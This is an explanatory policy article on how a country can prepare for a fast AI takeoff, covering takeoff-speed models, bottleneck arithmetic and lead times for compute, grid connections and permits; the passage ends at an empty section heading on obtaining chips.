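# Preparing a country for a fast AI takeoff: compute, factories, research and government

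## What an AI takeoff is and what it depends on

An AI takeoff is a period in which progress in artificial intelligence, or the economic growth that AI drives, speeds up sharply. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable successor. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". "Takeoff" is a broader term that also covers slower versions, in which the change takes years and much of it happens in factories and power stations.

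Before a better AI model can make a country richer, people have to run it on chips, supply the chips with electricity, test what the model proposes, build the result and approve its use. Preparation here means putting in place the things a country needs before it can benefit from AI progress and that take time to build, such as industrial facilities, records, laws and skills.

### Two kinds of takeoff

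A takeoff in AI capability is a sharp speed-up in what AI systems can do. A takeoff in the physical economy is a sharp speed-up in what a country makes, such as machines, buildings, electricity and medicines. People often use one word for both, though years could separate them. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, considered economic growth as a yardstick, for instance the number of years in which growth climbs from 5% to 30% a year, and decided against it. Growth is easy to measure, but AI abilities could explode while bottlenecks kept the effect on output small or late. (A bottleneck is a step or input whose shortage limits the whole, however plentiful the others are.)

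Even a takeoff in capability depends on physical infrastructure, because AI needs compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, for both training and inference. Training makes a model, and inference runs it each time someone asks it a question or sets it a task. More compute for inference can improve a model's answers as well as let it do more work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly improve models after the initial training, partly by letting them use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer. A country that trains no models of its own therefore still needs chips, and the quality of its AI depends partly on how many it has.

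### Davidson's measure

Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), instead measures a takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or does with the brain, so some of a plumber's work counts. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could finish doing so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough compute to run a copy of the AI for everyone it would replace.

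The 20% starting point is somewhat arbitrary, as Davidson admitted. A single success such as automated driving might carry AI past 5%, and by 50% the transformation could already be well under way. At 20%, the economic stakes are large but the transformation is still incomplete. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to labour, so a fifth of labour's share is about $10 trillion.

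He turned the definition into a number of years by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute needed to train the more capable AI, where effective compute is raw computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation counts as a doubling of quality. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and he thought anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. The speed is the sum of three growth rates: in the quality of algorithms, in computation per dollar, and in dollars spent on the largest training run. With people alone doing the research, this came to about half an order of magnitude a year, so the crossing would take 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years.

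A simulation that included more of the obstacles gave 12 years. When Davidson let AI help with the research, and help more as it automated more tasks, the estimate fell to 5 years. When he varied the assumptions, with difficulty ranging over a factor of a thousand or more, the median was about 3 years, with 10% of results under 0.8 years and 10% over 12.5.

These figures date from 2023 and are best treated as historical. Davidson then thought that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, and his model's median date for full automation was 2043. He also warned that the percentage would be hard to measure. For a government, the more important limitation is that the model left out the lag between developing an AI system and putting it to use. His three-year estimate is for a takeoff in capability and doesn't include delays such as those caused by a hospital's undigitised records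 or a town's lack of spare electricity.

### Three feedback loops

Feedback, in which AI helps to improve AI, shortened Davidson's estimate from 12 years to 5. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that Davidson has since joined, divides this feedback into three loops.

In the software loop, AI systems develop better training algorithms, data and ways of running models, which lead to better AI systems. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Each factory then produces more powerful chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run additional chip factories and do all the work that supplies them, including mining the raw materials.

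Each loop includes a delay. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and smaller adjustments to an existing model take much less. After a new chip technology is installed in factories, they need many months to produce a useful stock of chips. Building a new chip factory takes years. The software loop could therefore run four times a year, while a chip production loop that includes building a factory over three years would run once in that time.

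Forethought also expects AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then factory building. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can generate training data by recording their own staff doing it. In chip research, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice in firms that are not AI companies. The experiments are also physical, so an AI system cannot get quick feedback on whether it did the job well. Building factories involves all sorts of manual work, and robotics has progressed slowly compared with other branches of AI.

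A feedback loop, however fast it starts, keeps accelerating only if doubling the effort that goes in more than doubles what comes out. If it yields less, each round adds less than the last and progress slows. The software loop is the most likely to fade, because good ideas get harder to find. Forethought gave it about an even chance of accelerating, against 80% for chip production. The estimate for chip production is higher because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in the robots adds to that.

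The loops also favour different countries. Forethought thinks a software-only explosion would most probably happen in the United States, which has most of the compute and most of the leading developers. An explosion that also needed better chips would involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it needed more factories too, China and the Gulf states could play a larger part because of their industrial base and permissive regulation. A country without a leading AI laboratory has little influence over the software loop, but its factories, mines and power stations could matter a good deal to the chip production loop.

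The value of preparing depends on whether AI can by itself shorten the delays in expanding physical production. Forethought considers a scenario in which software improves so much within months that AI finds much quicker ways to build chip factories, and the feedback loops that depend on physical production are fast from the start. It also finds two slower scenarios plausible, in which those loops take years to speed up. In the slower scenarios, a country that already has the factories, or can build them quickly, starts years ahead.

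### Four systems and one battery

Other parts of the economy would also speed up unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology far more than drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. They point out that speeding up technology but not people has the same effect as slowing people down. They compare this to a century of inventions arriving at the usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

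A country has four systems to prepare: compute, production, research and administration. If compute is short, there are too few chips and too little power to run an excellent model for everyone who has work for it. If production is weak, factories can't make many of the new designs. If there are too few laboratories, AI proposes drugs and materials faster than researchers can test them. If administration is slow, finished products and half-built plants wait for official approval.

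Suppose an AI system designs a better battery for storing electricity on the grid in a week, when the same work used to take a team two years. Simulation can rule out bad candidates, but somebody still has to make the cells and test them until they wear out. At four charges a day, testing whether a cell survives 3,000 charges takes about two years.

The safety authority and the planning office come next, and each works to its own schedule. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even in the COVID-19 emergency, the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

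Then a company has to build a plant, which means ordering machines, finding a supply of materials and training workers. Finally, the grid operator has to work out how the new installation would affect the network, and may have to install a larger transformer before connecting it. The data centre running the AI that designed the battery may be in the same queue for a grid connection.

Suppose, using invented but not absurd numbers, that a new battery takes ten years: two for design, two for testing, one for approval, three for the plant and two for the grid connection. If an AI cuts design to a week, the total falls to about eight years, which makes the process 1.25 times as fast. Further improvement in the AI's design skill would save at most another week. If the company also builds the plant and the grid operator prepares the connection during testing and approval, the total falls to about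 three years. The battery might then fail its tests with its factory already under construction, so someone has to decide beforehand who bears that risk.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI now does much of the research work inside the leading AI laboratories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a way to track how much of the company's research and development AI performs, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the figures. The scale, which comes from the research institute Epoch AI, runs from no AI involvement to AI working without human involvement. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic's model, Claude, worked at that level in 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.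 The share rises above 90% when it includes work in which AI does large portions under close human direction. Claude had not reached the highest level in any area that Anthropic measured.

According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, by August Anthropic's employees were directing AI agents that worked about six hours for every human hour, and 19 in the research teams. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents that speed up AI research but do some parts of it better than others.

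Companies have reasons to overstate their progress, so an outside evaluation is more credible. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result: since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI. People still control the process. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model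 training on its own.

Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR that it made them, on average, around 12 times as productive. This figure is rough because it comes from informal polls, and it applies only to the newest model. Still, a twelvefold gain for the individual alongside a twofold gain for the company is what one would expect from the battery, since AI speeds up some steps while others take as long as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

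In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues thought it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically. METR's numbers put at least one laboratory in the accelerating case for now, but don't show how long that will last. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that an AI system able to design its own successor does not exist yet and is not inevitable.

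Factories have changed far less. In Poland, 6% of plants use AI to optimise their processes, and about half rate their own automation as low or minimal, according to a survey by the engineering company ABB. Rzeczpospolita reported the survey in October 2026 in *Fabryki chcą AI, ale problem jest w danych i długu technologicznym* ("Factories want AI, but the problem is data and technical debt"). Poland is behind the EU average, with 8.4% of its companies using AI in 2025 compared with 20% across the EU. But better-equipped factories are also at an early stage. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, a Google DeepMind robot model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, which leaves one attempt in 25 to be corrected.

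The Polish figures also show why a better model would not help such factories much. Only 9% of the firms have a complete data architecture, and the same information is often scattered across separate systems, spreadsheets and documents. Among IT managers at industrial companies, 84% said outdated systems had forced them to give up an AI pilot or project.

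## Finding out what would hold a country back

Poland's manufacturers were short of usable data, but another country may be short of something else. A government's first task is to find out what is holding its country back, because if it guesses wrong, it can spend years improving something that wasn't delaying anybody.

### Timing a project

A hypothetical factory project takes 30 months: 6 for design, 9 for the permit, 12 for construction and 3 for testing, one after another. If AI makes design ten times faster, that stage shrinks to 0.6 months and the whole project to 24.6. If AI also makes the permit ten times faster, the total falls to 16.5 months, and construction accounts for almost three-quarters of that.

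Halving the construction time without using any AI would have taken 6 months off the original schedule, slightly more than the 5.4 months saved by making design ten times faster. Computer engineers call this principle Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that can't be split among processors limits the speed of the whole. If a step takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s) times as fast. For design, f is 0.2 and s is 10, so the whole project becomes 1.22 times as fast.

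Officials can do this sum for real projects if they have the actual start and end dates of each stage. Planned schedules won't work because they leave out delays. Where stages overlap, only speeding up the longest chain of steps that depend on one another saves time. Software that lets a permit officer work twice as fast also halves the time a file waits behind others in the queue, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a quarterly committee meeting or a 60-day public consultation.

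### How far one input can replace another

One stage of a project can't replace another, so extra design work can't make up for a missing permit. An economy is more flexible. A factory short of machines can run them at night, and a laboratory short of technicians can use simulation so that it needs fewer experiments. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, firms cut their use of it, relative to the other, by σ per cent.

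A common formula for output with two equally weighted inputs is

Y = (½Aʳ + ½Bʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here Y is output, A is the work that AI does, and B is everything else, such as machines, building sites and technicians. A and B both start at 1, so output does too. When σ is 0.5, r is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2AB/(A + B). If B stays at 1 and AI does ten times as much work, output rises to 20/11, or 1.82. A hundred times as much work gives 1.98, and an unlimited amount gives 2.

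The same formula applies to the 30-month project, with the speed of each stage as the input. Design and permits take up half the time, so doing them ten times faster would make the whole project 30 ÷ 16.5 = 1.82 times as fast. If they took no time, the project would still take 15 months.

Other values of σ give very different results when B stays fixed:

| σ | Output with 10 times the AI work | With 100 times | With unlimited AI work |
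|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Output has no ceiling once σ reaches 1, and a σ just under 1 hardly limits output. At 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the starting output. The height of the ceiling depends on how far σ is below 1, so knowing only that it is below 1 isn't enough.

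Nobody knows σ for a whole economy with advanced AI, and even estimates for AI research alone fall on both sides of 1. The value of σ also depends on how long people have to adjust. A hospital can do little about a shortage of nurses within a year, but over ten years it can redesign wards and buy different equipment. B can also grow, because a country can build more of whatever is scarce.

### What growth models conclude about physical work

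Some economists have applied this reasoning to economies in which AI does the thinking while people still do much of the physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) starts from the observation that tasks people find effortless, such as walking or picking things up, take far more computing to automate than mathematics. The economist Pascual Restrepo had assumed that AI would eventually do all essential work with a finite amount of compute. Bara assumes that physical tasks need much more compute, and in some cases an infinite amount.

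In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of thinking. Output depends equally on both kinds of work, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1. With compute growing by about 22% a year, AI can do all the thinking after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. Between those dates, workers receive half of all income, whereas in Restrepo's model their share falls toward zero.

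The 92-year figure results from a unit error. Bara puts the world's AI capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations a second, but starts the example with 10²² operations a year, which is about 31.5 million times too low. With the corrected starting point, physical work becomes automatable after about 6 years, but the example has only half a million workers. For a billion workers, it would take about 44 years, or 13 if compute doubled every year. The model also counts only the computing and leaves out building the robots, so the example can't be used to predict dates.

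Bara's growth formula doesn't depend on the slip. While people do the physical work, output growth is a weighted average of growth in compute and in physical workers' productivity. With equal weights, compute growing by 20% a year adds 10 percentage points to output growth, and each 1% improvement in physical workers' productivity adds half a point. Bara concludes that better tools for those workers may be a better investment than additional compute.

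In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) treat data as the scarce input. AI learns each task from the data generated when people or machines perform it, so tasks that produce little data are slow to automate. They find that when tasks are strong complements, AI eventually takes over nearly all of them, but slowly. Without new investment in machines and chips, the share of tasks that people perform falls as a power law, so each further cut takes much longer than the one before. For example, if the share fell in proportion to 1/time, an economy that took ten years to reach 10% would need another ninety to reach 1%.

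Data from one task can also help automate related tasks. In one version of the model, a core of data-rich sectors automates quickly while people still do most of the work in the wider economy. When firms can also invest in more capital, growth becomes explosive even if tasks are strong complements, because AI keeps automating tasks that were scarce. The ceiling in the simple formula therefore lasts only as long as AI can't supply the scarce input.

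In the model, when tasks are complements, firms put too little capital into data-poor tasks early on because no firm considers what its data will be worth to others. A government could correct for that by paying for recordings of welding, cable-laying or nursing before any company finds it profitable. These results depend on the model's assumptions and aren't measurements of a real economy.

### Electric motors and the productivity J-curve

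The best-known historical case is the electrification of American factories. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why electricity took so long to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. Around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and they did not supply half until around 1920. Factory productivity rose sharply in the 1920s.

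Much of the delay in electrifying factories came from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Early adopters replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came when engineers gave every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. That usually required a new factory, and owners whose old one still worked had little reason to abandon it. Fast-growing industries switched first because they were building new factories anyway. A country building many new factories might adopt AI faster for the same reason.

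Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a related problem with the statistics in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm with 100 workers moves 10 of them off production to reorganise the work around a new technology. Output falls by about a tenth, and official figures show a drop in productivity because they don't count the reorganisation as output. When it later pays off, the figures overstate the gain because they don't count the earlier investment as an input. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, like a letter J. The economists estimated that counting the hidden investment associated with computer hardware and software would put the level of US productivity 15.9% above the official one at the end of 2017.

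A government can't tell from weak productivity figures whether AI is failing or firms are busy preparing for it. The figures can also change afterwards. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, points out that US statisticians later cut their count of jobs for March 2025 by almost 900,000, which changes the productivity estimates based on it.

Many companies in 2026 still use AI the way early factories used electric motors, without reorganizing their work around it. Boston Consulting Group's *Nearly Nine in Ten CEOs See Some Cost or Revenue Benefits* (2026) reports a survey of 152 chief executives at large companies. Nearly two-thirds said their companies pursue AI pilots, and 26% had made AI part of a wider transformation of the business. Mediafax's *AI produce deja bani serioși, dar există o problemă uriașă* ("AI is already making serious money, but there is a huge problem") reports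 an August 2026 survey of 1,050 executives by the consultancy BearingPoint. Only 13% had expanded their AI projects as fully as they had planned, and fewer than a third formally check before launch whether a project could expand. Both consultancies sell help with this problem, but the answers fit what David found.

### Whether institutions set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general argument from this history in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The paper separates invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them) and adoption (people and firms deciding to use the products). It argues that each has its own speed limit, and that the economy changes only once adoption is widespread. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take decades, and they reject the idea of a fast takeoff. By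 "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which also transformed society.

According to AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the main limits on how quickly AI is adopted are the need to build products, change how organisations work and comply with regulation. Misuse is an exception, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Harmful uses can therefore arrive well before useful ones, so a government shouldn't delay its defences just because the economy is changing slowly.

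Radiology is a common example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. According to the British magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic in the United States now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. The clinic adopted AI eagerly, but cheaper help with reading scans did not remove its need for people to do the rest of the job. The case is therefore better evidence of limited substitution than of slow adoption.

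By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expected AI to keep improving quickly and treated the automation of AI research as a serious possibility, but still expected human and organisational change to set the pace (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They also criticised people who point to a bottleneck and stop there. For example, a sceptic might respond to the claim that AI will soon cure most diseases by saying that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues thought the next question was how to make the trials faster, for instance by finding out what prevents regulators and companies from using more computer simulation.

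People who expect a fast takeoff reply that AI can speed up its own adoption. Much of what slows adoption is desk work, such as rewriting old software, cleaning up records, retraining staff and preparing applications, and AI is good at a growing share of it. An AI agent that can use the same software as an employee also requires less reorganisation than an electric motor did. And a new company can organise around AI from the start, as the new single-storey factories did with electricity.

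The reply is strong for some delays and weak for others. Executives in BearingPoint's survey named regulation as the main obstacle to expanding AI, followed by the difficulty of connecting it to old IT systems. AI can already help a lot with old IT systems. It can also help a company comply with a rule, but it can't change the rule. Adoption isn't always slow where safety is at stake, although Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to be slowest there. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, faster than operators can guard against the risks.

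The disagreement is largely about how much of the delay is work that AI can do, and how much is legal waiting periods, physical processes and decisions that people keep for themselves. The split will differ between countries and industries. A government could work out the split for its own country and industries from dated records of real projects.

### What readiness indexes count

Several organisations rank countries by their readiness for AI, though a government may not be able to identify its weak points from the rankings. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 economies and combines indicators of digital infrastructure, skills and labour-market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The consultancy Oxford Insights ranks 195 governments. According to a summary by the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais, its 2025 edition uses 69 indicators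 in six groups, one of which is "Policy Capacity", the ability to design and carry out AI policy in line with a clear national vision.

BCG's 2026 index covers more than 75 economies and uses 33 indicators. According to the Indian magazine Business Today, its six headings are ambition, skills, policy and regulation, investment, research and innovation, and ecosystem, which includes computing infrastructure and electricity. Ambition means having a national AI strategy and a government body dedicated to AI.

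BCG published the weights for the first edition of its index, *The AI Maturity Matrix* (Schwaerzler, Carrasco and colleagues, 2024). A country got 5 points out of 100 if it had an AI strategy and none if it didn't, with another 5 for a specialised agency or ministry. The price of electricity and access to supercomputers counted for 1 point each. The index counted how many data centres a country had, whatever their size. None of its 33 indicators measured how long it takes to connect a data centre, build a factory or get a permit.

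Rankings give points for a strategy partly because it is easy to check. Anyone ranking 195 countries needs facts that are available for all of them, and a strategy is usually on a government website. It is also reasonable to reward a strategy because it can get ministries to work together. But the points no longer separate strong countries from weak ones. In BCG's 2024 results, one group of countries averaged 38 points in total and the five leading countries averaged 68, but both groups scored the full 10 for ambition. More than a quarter of the weaker group's points came from having a document and an office. According to IT-Online, a South African news site, BCG's 2026 report describes ambition as near universal and calls "execution speed" the differentiator.

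Egypt's policy score is far above its overall score in Oxford Insights' 2025 index of government AI readiness. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that the country scored a perfect 100 on Policy Capacity but 57.5 overall, which placed it 51st. If the six groups count equally, Egypt averaged 49 on the other five.

None of this would matter much if high scores predicted results, but nobody seems to have published a convincing test of that for any of the three indexes. Schwaerzler and colleagues chose their weights using "internal expertise and consultations", then compared them with equal weights and ran a principal component analysis, which finds indicators that move together. Those checks show whether the ranking depends heavily on the weighting, but not whether high-scoring countries go on to adopt AI faster. Researchers could now test that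 by checking whether the 2024 scores predict AI adoption over the following two years better than national income does. The comparison with income is needed because rich countries tend to score well and adopt technology early whether or not the index measures anything useful.

A government can still use the indexes to spot a general weakness, such as a lack of AI specialists. BCG also suggests five signs that a country's plans are becoming real, including the speed of regulatory approvals and access to affordable electricity. A government can measure both of these itself.

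### Measuring the delays directly

Four measurements cover the four systems that a country has to prepare. Each is open to a familiar kind of cheating, often unintended.

| Measurement | What to count | How the figure becomes misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Months to connect 100 megawatts | From a complete request to the day the site can draw full power | The grid operator stops the clock when it signs an agreement |
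| Months to a working factory | From the decision to build until output reaches the planned rate | The company stops the clock at the opening ceremony |
| Experiments per day | Finished experiments with results that researchers can use | The laboratory counts failed and unreadable runs |
| Days to a permit decision | From the first application to a final answer, appeals included | The office restarts the clock whenever it asks for another document |

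Officials should start with 20 or 30 recent cases of each kind, drawn at random, because ministries like to present their showcase projects, which usually had a minister's help. The sample also has to include projects that are still stuck and ones that applicants abandoned. If half of all applicants abandon a grid request, the average for the other half makes the system look much faster than it is. The median and the slowest tenth are both worth reporting, since investors worry about the bad cases as much as the typical one. Comparisons between countries should stick to one kind of plant, because battery plants and chip plants have very different lead times.

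Past cases don't show what would happen with much better AI. To estimate that, a government could use the method in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), which is to choose one technology and define it concretely, state what the AI can do and what equipment it controls, and then estimate how long development would take. Epoch AI found only one public example that made its assumptions about AI explicit, in which the researcher Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and calculated that the system could double in size within weeks. A ministry could do the same for a product it cares about and compare the estimate with its own record on grid connections and permits. The difference would roughly measure how much delay comes from the country and how much from the technology.

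The measurements also need to cover volume, because AI will increase the number of requests as well as the speed of answering them. For example, an office that receives 95 permit applications a month and can decide 100 may have an acceptable average decision time. If AI makes applications so easy to prepare that the number triples to 285, the backlog will grow by 185 a month and exceed 2,200 after a year, which is 22 months of work. The same applies to a grid operator's study team or a testing laboratory. Each office should therefore also report the most cases it could handle in a month and how long it would take to double that number.

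The tests need repeating after each improvement, and at least once a year. In the 30-month project, permits were the obvious target at first, but once they took less than a month, only construction could still be shortened by much.

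## Securing chips, data centres and electricity

A slow grid connection is one of several delays between deciding to add compute and using it. Someone also has to estimate how much the country needs, find a site, obtain the chips, build the data centre and keep it running. A country can finish all its own paperwork and still be waiting for chips, because the factories that make them are usually abroad and fully booked.

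Most of the lead times below come from *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), by the International Energy Agency (IEA), and *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), by Epoch AI. The permit figure comes from *AI Preparedness*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels.

| Step | Lead time | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Permit for a data centre | Can exceed 4 years in the EU | Differing national procedures, access to land and energy |
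| Grid connection | 5 to 10 years in many places | Queues, network studies, new power lines |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years | Manufacturers' order books |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years | Manufacturers' order books |
| Buying chips | About 6 months in 2025 | Memory, packaging and advanced silicon |
| Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years, or 2 to 3 for a very large one | Construction and fitting out |
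| Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years | Delivery of lithography machines |
| New advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years | Permits, construction and start-up |

### How much compute to plan for

Planners usually measure compute in gigawatts (GW), the electrical power that the data centres can draw. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Filling a gigawatt of capacity with AI servers costs about $44 billion, including $30 billion for the computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A gigawatt supports more computing as chips improve. Over the past decade, the best AI chips have done 30 to 40% more work per watt each year. If that continued, a gigawatt of 2031 chips would do roughly four or five times as much work as a gigawatt of 2026 chips.

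A country can estimate how much power it needs for AI from expected use. Suppose ten million office workers each give AI agents 100 tasks a day. The IEA estimates that chips use roughly 50 watt-hours when an agent reasons through a task in several steps, compared with a fraction of a watt-hour for a short written answer. At 50 watt-hours a task, the agents would use 50 gigawatt-hours a day. That requires about 2 GW if they work around the clock, or about 6 GW if they do all the work in eight office hours. Cooling and other equipment add to both figures.

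The estimate goes out of date quickly. The IEA's online summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Meanwhile, people have moved on to uses that take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple question. A ministry therefore needs to estimate a range and recalculate it every year.

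The other way is to aim for a share of the world total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, takes this approach. It puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the start of 2026 and about 370 GW by 2031. Europe's current share is about 5%. Existing and announced projects would give Europe about 2 GW by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031, still under 6% of the world total. In the more ambitious version of the scenario, Europe aims for 15%.

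Fifteen per cent of 370 GW is about 55 GW. Data centres running at that power all year would use about 480 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. Germany uses roughly 500 TWh a year in total, and the IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. Europe would also need 34 GW more than its announced projects provide. At $44 billion per gigawatt, that would cost about $1.5 trillion.

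The IEA's own projections are much lower. Its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), projects that the world's data centres will use 1,000 TWh in 2030, with AI accounting for about three-quarters of the growth. Europe's 55 GW would use almost half of that if it ran flat out, but data centres rarely do. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026), the same outlook puts the capacity of data centres of all kinds at 120 GW today, with another 120 GW to come by 2030. If those 240 GW use 1,000 TWh, they run at about 48% of capacity, and at that rate 55 GW would use about 230 TWh. Operators have good reason to run expensive AI chips harder, so the real figure would probably be between 230 and 480 TWh.

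The two forecasts also differ on how much AI capacity there will be. If three-quarters of the IEA's additional 120 GW is for AI, the world would have about 120 GW of AI data centres in 2030. Europe 2031 forecasts 370 GW in 2031, with growth slowing to about 25 per cent a year by then, which implies about 300 GW in 2030. Fifteen per cent of the world's AI compute in 2030 could therefore mean either 18 GW or 45 GW.

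Chip supply makes the lower forecast more likely for the next few years. Analysts cited by the IEA think that memory production can support at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. Starting from 30 GW, that allows about 80 GW by the end of 2027. Reaching 370 GW by the end of 2031 would then take more than 70 GW a year, about three times the current limit. This is possible if memory makers expand quickly, and the IEA thinks demand could exceed its projections after 2030. But a government that treats 370 GW as the central case is assuming that several shortages will end in time.

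Sites and permits are cheap compared with chips, so a country could prepare enough sites and grid connections for the high estimate of demand but fund only enough chips for the low one, adding more as demand becomes clear. CFG recommends that governments commission demand scenarios that account for the possibility of very capable AI, because investing too little would deepen dependence on other countries and investing too much could bring poor returns and a political backlash.

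### Finding a site and connecting it

Access to power matters most in choosing a data centre site. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that distance from users matters little, because a model takes far longer to generate an answer than the network takes to carry it around the world. Planners can therefore look for spare electricity first, even far from large cities, and then check land, cooling and fibre-optic links.

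The developer then applies to the grid operator, whose engineers study whether the network can supply the site safely and which new lines or substations it would need. A new high-voltage line can take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, the IEA found in 2025. In the United States, planning, permits and construction take about ten years on average, according to a government review cited by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. A state that counts only the costs inside its own borders can block a line that would benefit its neighbours.

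Speculative applications lengthen the wait for a grid connection. In December 2024 large customers in Texas, about three-quarters of them data centres, had asked for 63 GW. By January 2026 they had asked for more than 230 GW, while the state's record demand was 85 GW. The 140 data centres proposed in the UK would need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers won't build most of these projects, but engineers still have to study them.

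Several grid operators now ask for larger deposits and proof that a project is ready, and some connect projects in the order they are ready instead of the order they applied. Others offer a "non-firm" connection, which the operator may cut back when the network is under strain. A data centre cut back for 100 hours a year would have to use batteries or pause work for about 1% of the time, but it might avoid waiting years for a new line. Such a connection suits AI training and overnight agents better than a hospital's diagnostic system, so a country should decide beforehand which work it can interrupt.

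A connection also needs transformers, which change the voltage between the power lines and the site. Waiting times for transformers and cables doubled in the three years to 2025. Grid companies can save time by agreeing on a few standard designs and ordering some transformers before they know which site will use them. A standard transformer that one project no longer needs can go to another.

### Obtaining chips

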